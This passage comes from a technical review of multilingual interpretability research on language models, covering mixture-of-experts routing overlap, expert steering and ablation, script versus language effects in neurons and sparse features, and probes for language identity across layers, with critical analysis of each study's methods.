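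These correlations could arise even if similar routing does not improve the answers. If a model represents the meaning of a Bambara sentence poorly, that could cause it both to route the sentence differently from its English version and to answer incorrectly. Researchers have to change the routing to test whether it affects the answers.

Bandarkar and colleagues first looked for experts that the router chose much more often for English mathematics or medical text than for general English text. They then raised these experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. The milder version adds half a standard deviation of the layer's scores:

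z′ = z + 0.5 s(z)

The stronger version of the steering raises an expert's score to the highest in the layer, so the router is almost certain to select it. Steering for mathematics involved only 22 experts in Qwen3, 12 in Phi-3.5-MoE and 9 in GPT-OSS.

| Model | Mathematics, before | After | Medicine, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
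| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

These are averages over the non-English languages. English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models, which is evidence against the experts improving mathematics regardless of language. Results for individual languages varied widely. Swahili scores rose by 9.6 points in GPT-OSS, while Thai scores fell by 4.4 points in Qwen3, or 11 of the 250 mathematics questions asked in each language.

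The intervention works only under narrow conditions. Steering layers slightly outside the middle region made the models significantly worse, and so did random changes to the routing. Switching experts off never helped, whether they specialised in a task or in non-English text. Also boosting experts for non-English text in the first and last layers removed most of the gains. The best strength and selection threshold differed between models, and tuning them for each model probably inflates the reported gains somewhat.

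Chen and colleagues tried a related method on Qwen3, steering the middle layers towards shared experts that a dominant language uses often. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems in six languages rose by 1.9 points when the dominant language was English and by 0.7 when it was Chinese. Swahili accuracy rose by 7.2 points with English, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the 1.9-point average gain. Accuracy in Japanese and German did not change. These figures are for the best steering strength the researchers tried. Steering the early or late layers lowered performance.

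The method of Bandarkar and colleagues helped less on other models. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, applied it to OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with three tasks in six languages, and average scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. All three models are older or smaller than those that gained more, and may have less English ability to transfer to other languages.

### Removing the experts that languages do not share

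Steering tests the experts that languages share. Chen and colleagues also tested experts that languages do not share, by preventing the router from choosing them. They called an expert exclusive to a language if it was among that language's 15 most-used experts in a layer and the language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's use across ten languages, each counted equally. They blocked these experts in five layers at a time while Qwen3 solved mathematics problems.

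| Layers blocked | Average accuracy | Swahili accuracy | French accuracy | French language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Early (0–4) | 73.1% | 6.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Middle (22–26) | 83.6% | 48.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Late (43–47) | 78.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

With the late French experts blocked, the model almost never answered consistently in French when it was supposed to, yet it solved slightly more problems. Choosing the output language and solving the problem therefore depend at least partly on different experts. Blocking early experts instead often led the model to misread the problem.

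The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because those layers contain fewer exclusive experts to block. Blocking the same number of experts at each depth would be fairer. "Exclusive" is also a loose label, because an expert can meet the 40% criterion for Bengali and still be used heavily for other languages. Blocking the early Bengali experts cut accuracy in Swahili, an unrelated language, from 54.8% to 34.4%.

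### Same problems, three languages

High overlap in the middle layers could come from a shared way of solving problems, from chance, or from experts that process almost any text. Deng and colleagues designed a comparison that separates some of these explanations. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish. The model routes among 64 experts in each layer they studied.

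They identified up to eight "task experts" per layer by subtracting each expert's average routing weight on general text from its weight on correctly solved mathematics problems, and keeping the experts with the largest differences. This should exclude experts that handle punctuation or common words in both kinds of text. They then calculated the intersection over union of the sets of task experts.

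| Comparison | Overlap | Experts in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in two languages | 0.458 | about 5 |
| Mathematics and general knowledge, both in English | 0.054 | fewer than 1 |
| Random sets of eight | 0.071 | about 1 |

The random sets show how much overlap to expect from set size alone, and the earlier formula for chance overlap gives nearly the same value, 0.067. Even the lowest overlap between languages, 0.410, would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 draws.

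Mathematics and general knowledge shared slightly fewer experts than random sets would. They would have shared many if the method mostly found experts that respond to any exam question. Overlap between languages on the same task was about 8.4 times the overlap between tasks in the same language, so the choice of these experts depends much more on the task than on the language.

Deng and colleagues also kept the problems constant when they compared how heavily each language relies on the shared task experts. They used only problems that the model solved in English, Chinese and Spanish but not in Japanese, so that neither differences in subject or difficulty nor failed attempts in one of the three languages could distort the result. The shared task experts received 18.4% of the routing weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. These shares are almost equal, but the comparison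 does not cover the other experts, which received more than four fifths of the weight.

The routing data came from the solutions the model wrote, and solutions to the same problem contain much the same numbers and calculations in any language. Some of the five shared experts may therefore be shared because they respond to digits and equations. Repeating the comparison with a task that involves no numbers, such as verbal logic, would test this. The analysis also covers only problems the model solved, and its routing on these may differ from its usual routing in a weaker language.

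Deng and colleagues then used these experts in training. When the model had solved a problem in English but failed in another language, they trained its routing in that language to resemble the successful English routing. Across three models, three tasks and six languages, this method scored an average of 2.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using English as the reference raised Japanese scores 3.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.7 for Chinese and 1.2 for Spanish. All three references helped, but English helped most, which the researchers attribute to the model's higher accuracy in English.

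### One expert, many neurons

These results all count whole experts, but languages that share an expert may still use different neurons inside it. If the router sends every token from two languages to the same expert, but each language activates a separate set of 200 of its 1,000 neurons, their overlap is 1 when counted in experts and 0 when counted in neurons. Expert overlap can therefore overstate how much capacity languages share.

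Overlap in expert routing can understate how much two languages share. The penalty for uneven use of experts encourages some redundancy, so two languages may use different experts that have similar functions. Routing comparisons also leave out the attention parts of each layer, which process every token in every language.

### Placing new experts by counting neurons

Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, use language-specific neurons to decide where a model needs more capacity, in the form of experts, for a new language. They started with Llama-3.2-3B, which has no experts, and extended it to Greek, Turkish or Hungarian by training new experts on 2 billion tokens of text in that language. They set the number of experts in each layer according to how many language-specific neurons the original model had there.

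To find those neurons, they scored how reliably a neuron's highest activations pick out text in one language, and kept the top 1,000 for English and for the new language. If S is the number of these neurons in a layer, counting any that appear in both lists once, then

experts = 1 + round(5 × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S))

For English and Greek, layer 0 had the most neurons (342) and therefore received six experts, while layer 11 had the fewest (6) and received one. Layer 26 had 238 neurons, which gives 1 + round(3.45), or four experts. The 28 layers received 49 experts in total.

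The main comparison is with LayerMoE, an earlier method that used 84 experts and assigned more of them to layers where attention represents the languages less similarly. The table shows average scores on four multiple-choice tests in the new language.

| New language | Original model | LayerMoE (84 experts) | NeuronMoE (47–50 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| Turkish | 44.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
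| Hungarian | 45.7 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

Li and Yanaka describe the performance as comparable, with about 40% fewer parameters, but the 40% is the reduction in the number of experts, not in the size of the whole model. NeuronMoE scored lower than LayerMoE on all 12 combinations of test and language behind these averages, and achieved between half and two thirds of LayerMoE's improvement over the original model. For Greek, it did better than LayerMoE in English, though by less than one point on each test. Each result comes from a single training run.

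The published breakdown by expert suggests that the totals include the 28 original feed-forward blocks. If so, LayerMoE added 56 experts and NeuronMoE added only 21 for Greek, with none in most of the middle layers. NeuronMoE would then have achieved more improvement per added expert. But adding fewer experts could have this effect wherever they are placed, if each added expert helps less than the one before.

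Li and Yanaka did not compare their placement of 49 experts with the same number spread evenly, placed at random or assigned by LayerMoE's rule, so their results do not show that neuron counts are a good guide to placement. They did test a version based only on English neurons, which averaged 47.3 in Greek, compared with 48.1 for the full method at the same stage of training. They conclude that the new language's neurons matter, but the English version also had 12 fewer experts.

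The neuron counts raise another doubt. Of the language-specific neurons in layer 0, 322 are English and only 21 are Greek. The method therefore assigns the most experts to this layer almost entirely because of English, which the model already handles well. After training, two of the five new experts in this layer had no strongly Greek-specific neurons, and the other three had between 19 and 61 each, out of 19,456. In the last layer, one new expert had 405 (2.1% of its neurons) and the other two had none.

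A layer with few language-specific neurons may still need more capacity for a new language, because adding the language could put more demand on shared neurons without creating specific ones. More experts can reduce this competition between languages. In models with the same number of experts in every layer, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, found that using 32 experts per layer removed most of the drop in performance from adding languages. Neuron counts indicate where a model distinguishes between languages, but there is not yet good evidence that they also show where it lacks capacity.

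## The same language in two scripts: the romanization experiment

A language-specific neuron or feature might respond to the language itself, to its vocabulary or only to its script. Rewriting a text in another script helps separate these possibilities, because the language and the words stay the same. In April 2026, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues reported in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* that models have mostly different language-specific units for the same text in its native script and in Latin letters. They concluded that models process the two scripts separately. However, they compared only a small and unusual part of each network, and the models often understood the rewritten text poorly. Tests that count all active features find much more overlap between scripts.

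### Native and romanized text

Verma and colleagues used translated sentences from FLORES+, an extended version of FLORES, in 11 languages. Nine of these use non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian and Chinese. The researchers converted the sentences into Latin letters with a standard transliteration program, making one version with diacritics (marks such as the line in "ā") and one without. They then searched for language-specific units separately in the original text and in each of the two romanized versions.

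To find neurons, they used the entropy score of Tang and colleagues and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. For sparse-autoencoder features, they used the adaptation of that score from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025). A feature qualifies only if, in at least one language, it is active on 10% of tokens and in 98% of examples.

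In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between a language's native and romanized units was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and features. Romanized text, such as Hindi in Latin letters, shared almost no units with English. Among neurons, overlap between the native and romanized scripts peaked at about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16. Among sparse features, it stayed low throughout, although in Gemma 2 2B it rose somewhat in the middle layers. Even the two romanized versions, which differ only in their diacritics, had mostly different units.

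These overlaps are low but above chance. Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 neurons, so each search selected about 1,300. Even if all 1,300 counted towards Hindi in both searches, random selection would give an overlap of 0.005, or about 0.05 if only a tenth of the model's neurons were active enough to be eligible. The average overlap for this model was about 0.11.

### Shuffled words and language typology

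To test whether the units depend on grammar, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated the search. Many languages kept most of their units. The average overlap was about 0.60, and it often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Llama 3.2 1B, the sparse features for several languages in Latin script changed more, but their neurons did not.

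The researchers conclude that language-specific units reflect the surface form of a text more than its syntax. The shuffling test supports the claim about syntax, but it cannot separate the effect of script from that of vocabulary, because a neuron that responds to Hindi words would still respond to them in shuffled order. The same neuron might stop responding to romanized Hindi only because the model does not recognise the words. Languages that share a script also shared many of these units, which is better evidence for an effect of script, although such languages are often related, and that could also explain the overlap.

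The same difficulty affects the study's probes for typology, the structural and historical properties linguists use to classify languages. Verma and colleagues tested how well a unit's average activity in each language predicts that language's family, syntax and sound system. Neurons selected in both scripts made the best predictors. They could predict sound systems mainly from the deepest layers, and language family from the early ones. But Russian and Bulgarian are both Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, so an early neuron that detects Cyrillic letters would also help predict language family.

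The scoring is also generous, because it takes each unit's best result among all the properties in a group, using only a small number of languages. Some of these maximums will be high by luck, especially in groups with many properties. Repeating the analysis with the properties assigned to languages at random would show how high the maximums get by chance.

### What the ablations support

The researchers then changed the selected neurons' activity to see which ones the model's predictions depend on. They set neurons from the shuffling test to zero. For the romanization test, they replaced neurons' values on English text with their average on Hindi text, and vice versa. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, divided by its value in the unmodified model. Changing random neurons gave ratios between 0.94 and 1.06.

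| Neurons changed | English, Llama 3.2 1B | English, Llama 3 8B | Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after shuffling | 1.12 | 0.93 | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| Lost after shuffling | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Kept after romanization | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Lost after romanization | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 7.74 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on neurons that persist through changes in surface form. The Hindi results for shuffling fit this conclusion, and zeroing those neurons made the smaller model mix Latin and Devanagari letters within a word. The romanization results suggest the opposite, because neurons that persist through a change of script have little effect, while script-specific neurons have large effects. In an appendix, the researchers themselves conclude that script-specific neurons matter most.

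The number of neurons in each group may explain both patterns. If the two sets are equally large, an overlap of 0.60 means that 75% of a language's neurons remain in the set after shuffling, while an overlap of 0.11 means that only 20% remain after romanization. In Hindi, the group that was probably larger had the larger effect in both tests. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect, so the selected neurons matter, but a fair comparison between groups would change the same number in each.

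The perplexities also look wrong. The published differences imply that the unmodified 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,350 on English, while a working model of that size would normally be in the tens. The researchers attribute the value of 0.31 for Hindi to the model switching to English, which is easier for it to predict. That would lower perplexity only if they measured it on the model's own continuations, since a model that switches to English should predict a fixed Hindi text worse. The ablations are therefore weak evidence for either conclusion.

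### Whether each script takes up its own capacity

Verma and colleagues' main finding, which they call "capacity fragmentation", is that a model uses separate internal features for versions of a language that differ only superficially. If this applied to the whole network, a second script could take up nearly as much capacity as a second language.

The comparison covers too little of the network to show this. Each search selects 1% of the neurons, so even two sets with nothing in common would make up only 2% of them. The sparse features are an even smaller fraction. With somewhat stricter settings, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. That averages 36 for each of the 15 languages, or two or three per layer. With so few, a single feature can change a layer's overlap considerably.

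The selection also excludes the units most likely to be shared. Fewer than 98% of Hindi sentences will activate a feature that responds to earthquakes, so it cannot qualify, even if it responds equally well to both scripts. The features that qualify are active in nearly every sentence of a language, and unsurprisingly, many of them respond to its letters or common word pieces.

Searching separately in each script creates another problem, because the entropy score compares a language with all the others in the same run. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script and, in native scripts, on 2% of tokens in each of the ten other languages. Its score is 1.14. Bengali, Marathi and Urdu share many words with Hindi, and the shared words look more alike in Latin letters. If romanizing those three languages makes the neuron active on 60% of their tokens too, its score rises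 to 1.63 and it may no longer qualify as Hindi-specific, even though its response to Hindi is unchanged. Recording how often the Hindi neurons found in the native-script run are active on romanized Hindi would avoid this problem.

Fragmentation is still possible, because language-specific neurons could be only the most visible part of a wider separation. Testing that requires comparing the other 98–99% of units.

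### How well the models understand romanized text

Machine romanization produces text that people rarely write. Letter-by-letter conversion turns the Hindi word for "time" into *samaya*, but Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters usually write *samay*. Removing the diacritics from romanized Chinese also removes its tone marks, which distinguish many words. Karne points out that the experiment therefore changes both the script and how natural the text is.

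Verma and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity with the text cannot explain the low overlap, because larger models can translate it. They had the models translate sentences in native and romanized script into English and scored each result by its similarity to a reference translation. Unrelated sentences appear to score about 0 on this scale.

| Language | Native, Llama 3.2 1B | Romanized, Llama 3.2 1B | Native, Llama 3 8B | Romanized, Llama 3 8B |
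|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The 1B model, which provides most of the study's results, performed poorly on romanized text except in Russian and Bulgarian. The 8B model averaged 0.33 on the nine romanized languages, compared with 0.16 for the 1B model, and its overlap between scripts was about 0.25, compared with 0.11. The researchers stress that separation between scripts persisted in the 8B model and in Gemma 2 9B, but the difference between the two Llama models is what one would expect if poor comprehension of romanized text caused part of the separation.

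Romanized Russian is the strongest evidence for the paper's explanation, since the 8B model translated it nearly as well as Russian in Cyrillic. The paper also cites Spanish, but Spanish already uses Latin letters, so romanization barely changes it. Plotting overlap against translation quality for each language would test the explanation more directly than averaging across languages.

### Scripts that people actually use

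Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne compared 300 Serbian sentences in the two scripts, counting every sparse feature active at the last token. The average overlap across layers was 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, the overlap between scripts was higher than the overlap between an English sentence and its rewording (0.63) or between a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation in the same script (0.50). The Cyrillic versions contained about 14% more tokens on average, but differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap.

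An earlier test with 30 sentences suggests that larger models separate the scripts less. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared five Gemma 3 models. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence in two scripts and about 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. The difference grew from about 0.08 to 0.44.

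Counting all active features is probably one reason these overlaps are so much higher than those in the romanization experiment. But the studies differ in their models, autoencoders and languages, and in how familiar the text is. Measuring the overlap of all active features for romanized Hindi, and of only language-specific ones for Serbian, would show how much the choice of features affects the overlap.

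Serbian also provides some evidence that using two scripts makes features less reliable. The content features that Karne found less reliable in Serbian failed about equally often in the two scripts at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. By layer 53, they failed on 26% of the Latin versions and 35% of the Cyrillic ones, perhaps because Cyrillic is the rarer script for Serbian in training data. These failures don't necessarily mean the model has lost the content, because a related feature may be active in place of the missing one.

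Separation near the output may partly reflect the choice of which letters to write. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts with the romanized forms that people commonly use. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could hardly identify a sentence's script from its average activity, but in later layers it did so almost perfectly. In the Aya Expanse models the probe succeeded at most layers, so the difficulty in early layers is not general. Adding the average difference in activity between the two scripts to a model's activity usually switched the script of its answers and largely preserved their content.

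Gurgurov and colleagues switched the script of Llama 3.1 8B's answers by changing the activity of five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They gave the model 70 questions in romanized Hindi and replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the same questions in Devanagari. The model then answered in Devanagari every time, but it never did when only the top three heads were changed. Heads found with Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of five other languages, including Russian and Greek. A model can therefore control script partly through a few components that serve several languages. Verma and colleagues could not have found this because they examined only the feed-forward blocks.

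Training models on different scripts tests the capacity claim more directly. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, trained encoder models on romanized text from the start, so the models were familiar with it. For scripts whose signs stand for individual sounds, romanization reduced the number of tokens per word with negligible loss in performance. If separate scripts wasted much capacity, one might expect a single script to clearly improve performance, but romanization also discards information, which could cancel out a gain.

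### When shared spellings raise overlap

Spelling can also make overlap too high. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examine how strongly neurons respond to a repeated word form. They took 407 English words with several meanings, such as "bank", from a collection in which people had labelled each word's meaning. They compared neuron activity at these words in pairs of sentences with the same or different words and the same or different meanings.

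In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with two meanings produced more similar activity than two words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the former and 0.076 for the latter. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

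A positive value means that word form contributes more than meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. The researchers argue that this effect does not come only from the input, where R was between 0.71 and 0.88 across models. But their criterion was a higher value inside the network than at the input, and most of the GPT-2 values are lower. The effect may therefore begin with the input tokens and fade with depth. Sparse features do not remove it, since 18–36% of those active on the test words responded about equally to both meanings.

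The study covers only English, but translations also repeat word forms, such as names, numbers and words like "hospital" in English and Spanish. Suppose a passage and its translation each activate 1,000 features, and 300 of these respond to the spelling of names and numbers in both versions. If the other 700 in each version are all different, the overlap is 300 of 1,700 distinct features, or 0.18, even though the two versions share no representation of meaning. Comparing with unrelated passages would not correct this, because those passages contain different names and numbers.

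A better baseline would use passages on another subject that contain the same names and numbers. Researchers could also change the names and numbers in one translation and measure how much the overlap falls. Leaving shared tokens out of the count is simpler but less thorough, because attention carries information from a name to the words after it. Comparing languages without a common alphabet, as in the Haiku study, removes most shared spellings but not digits.

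Researchers could also extend Ait Hou and Hwa's design to pairs of languages, using words that look the same but differ in meaning.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same spelling | English "hospital", Spanish *hospital* | English "pie", Spanish *pie* ("foot") |
| Different spelling | English "dog", Spanish *perro* | English "dog", Spanish *árbol* ("tree") |

If "dog" and *perro* activate more of the same units than English "pie" and Spanish *pie* ("foot") do, meaning contributes more to the overlap than spelling does. Repeating the comparison at each layer would show whether overlap still peaks in the middle layers when the words are spelled differently.

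## Portuguese and Spanish in Llama 3.2: language identity in every layer

Shared names and digits can make two languages look more alike inside a model than they are. High overlap can also mislead researchers into thinking that a layer no longer distinguishes the languages. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.2 1B, the small model used for most of the romanization results. They could identify a sentence's language from its vectors in each of the 16 layers. This is compatible with heavy sharing, because a tiny difference in activity is enough to identify a language. Their experiments leave mostly open whether each layer uses that information.

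### Parallel sentences and language averages

Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament debates, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, they averaged each sentence's token vectors to get one vector per sentence, and averaged the sentence vectors within each language. They then checked which language's average each sentence was nearest to. If a layer held no information about language, about a third of sentences would be nearest their own language's average.

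| Layer | Portuguese nearest its own average | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The lowest figure in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. On TED talk transcripts, the lowest was 92.1%, for French in layer 3.

### Strings that belong to both languages

Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They had native speakers of each language check the strings, then compared them with the averages from the parliamentary debates. They also made unambiguous versions by putting a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence in front. The table gives the results for ten of the layers.

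| Layer | Ambiguous, nearest Portuguese | Ambiguous, nearest Spanish | Ambiguous, nearest French | Clearly Portuguese, nearest Portuguese | Clearly Spanish, nearest Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
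| 13 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% | 3% | 99% |

The ambiguous strings lean towards Spanish from layer 4, but most are nearest Portuguese again in layer 8. In layer 15, every string is nearest French, including the clearly Portuguese and Spanish ones, so the comparison no longer identifies the language. Perhaps short news-style sentences differ too much from parliamentary speeches by that layer. In eight layers (3 to 8, 12 and 13), at least 97% of the clearly Portuguese and clearly Spanish versions are nearest the average for their own language. The ambiguous strings lean towards Spanish in six of these eight, so there seems to be a preference for Spanish, but it does not hold in every layer from 4 onwards.

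The third experiment measured how far the opening sentence moves the string that follows it. Martins and Dunn left the opening sentence out of the average, so they compared the same tokens with and without it. Any change must therefore have reached those tokens through attention. A French opening moved the strings towards the French average more than the other openings moved them towards theirs, although none of the strings could be French. The effect was smallest in the first and last layers. The shift towards the opening's language is the study's best evidence that the language signal reflects more than each word's spelling.

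Portuguese openings moved the strings more than Spanish openings, and the movement was more concentrated in the 100 vector dimensions most informative about language. Martins and Dunn take this as further evidence that the strings start out closer to Spanish. However, in their published examples the Spanish and French openings both mean "there's no way out", while the Portuguese one means "I informed him about this yesterday", so some of the difference may come from the openings' meanings. Using translations of a single opening would rule this out.

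### A classifier for 201 languages

For the last experiment, Martins and Dunn trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the language of a sentence, using 5,000 sentences in each of 201 language varieties. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most sentences in a language and rarely mislabels other sentences as that language.

| Layer | All languages | Portuguese | Spanish | Galician | Hindi |
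|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The average stays between 0.88 and 0.91 across layers and is no lower in the middle layers than in the last one. Hindi is harder to identify because the classifier confuses it with other languages written in Devanagari.

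These scores need a baseline, because the words of a sentence already reveal its language. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 0.93 on 201 languages for a classifier that reads only the text. The tests differed, but the similar scores suggest that the layers may simply preserve information about which words the sentence contains. Training the classifier used on the layers on the token vectors before the first layer would show how much the layers add.

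### How languages can share almost everything and stay distinguishable

Suppose Portuguese and Spanish activate the same 100 units in a layer, and each also activates one unit that the other never activates. The intersection over union is 100 / 102, or 0.98. A classifier that uses only the two unshared units still identifies the language every time, because one reliable difference is enough.

Two languages can also differ in position without having any units of their own. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied this in XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. They described each of 88 languages by its average vector and the directions in which its vectors vary most. When they restricted one language's vectors to another language's average and directions, the model's predictions became much worse. When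 they kept the language's own average and borrowed only the directions, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with its own directions. The languages therefore vary in similar ways around different centres, roughly as if

vector = shared meaning + language offset

In a simplified layer with three coordinates, the first two could represent meaning and the third could represent language. A Portuguese sentence might be at (4, 2, 1), its Spanish translation at (4, 2, −1) and an unrelated Portuguese sentence at (−3, 5, 1). The sentence and its translation would be 2 apart, while the two Portuguese sentences would be about 7.6 apart. The layer would therefore group sentences mainly by meaning, although the sign of the third coordinate would still show which language each sentence is in.

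If meanings average out to zero, the language averages in this example are at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and every sentence is nearest its own language's average. The result would be 100%, even though each sentence is much closer to its translation than to most sentences in its own language. The test therefore cannot show that language outweighs content in every layer, as Martins and Dunn conclude from their 98–99%. An average over 400,000 sentences has hardly any particular content, so a sentence's meaning has little effect on which average is nearest. A fairer test would compare a sentence's distance to its translation with its distance to unrelated sentences in the same language.

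Large models can also hold language information in a small part of their activity. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In many layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a few directions accounted for 98% of the variation between vectors. In the layer where one measure of sharing peaked, there were only two such directions. A probe identifying which of ten languages a text was in did no better than chance when restricted to these dominant directions, but was right 96–99% of the time when restricted to the remaining ones.

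The same models showed heavy sharing between languages on a measure based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.63 and SmolLM3-3B at 0.70, compared with 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. Tokens from different languages can therefore be close neighbours even when a probe can still classify them by language.

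### What averaging adds

Averaging over a sentence makes a weak language signal look strong. In the example with 100 shared units, suppose each odd unit fires on 10% of tokens in its language. A classifier given one token can identify the language from the odd unit 10% of the time and is at chance otherwise, so its accuracy is 55%. If tokens are independent, the odd unit has a 96% chance of firing at least once in a 30-token sentence, which raises accuracy to 98%.

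Probes can often identify the language from a single token, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes for five languages on only the last token of each sentence. In six models, accuracy was at chance before the first layer, presumably because the last token is often the same in several languages. After one layer it was 93–100%, so attention had added information about the language to a token that did not identify it by itself. Average accuracy across all layers was 93–96% in five of the models and 86% in GPT-OSS-20B. In BLOOM-560M, however, single-token probes do worse in the middle layers, as Riemenschneider and Frank found.

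These results also largely answer the objection that Martins and Dunn studied one small model, at least on whether the language is readable. Any model that continues Portuguese text in Portuguese should carry some such signal, because the information has to pass through the middle layers to reach the end. Martins and Dunn's findings contradict the claim that the middle layers contain no language information. They write that the findings directly contradict earlier work on those layers, but most of the evidence for a shared middle concerns how many units languages share.

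### Readable information and used information

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it at that point. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this difference in BERT. They trained a linear probe to detect a property of the text, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps until no probe could detect the property. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words from its final layer.

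| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect both part of speech and phrase boundaries well, but only removing part of speech hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the final step. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property affected the predictions.

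The same approach can test whether a model uses language identity. Chang and colleagues found that XLM-R does. When they moved its vectors to another language's average and restricted them to that language's main directions, the share of predicted tokens from that language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. The interventions on output language described earlier also show that models use language identity. It remains unclear how much each layer depends on it.

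*LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two feature directions for a language from Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time, raised the model's prediction error substantially in that language and hardly at all in others. The effect was generally larger in later layers. For English, it was close to zero at most layers, perhaps because the features for English also represent general concepts.

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed several directions at once, which they chose to separate the average vectors of 11 languages. Removing them in the lower and middle layers usually improved answers to mathematics problems and left the language of the answers stable. In the upper layers, the removal made the model answer in the wrong language much more often. They conclude that the model can reason largely without language-specific information but depends on it to write the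 answer.

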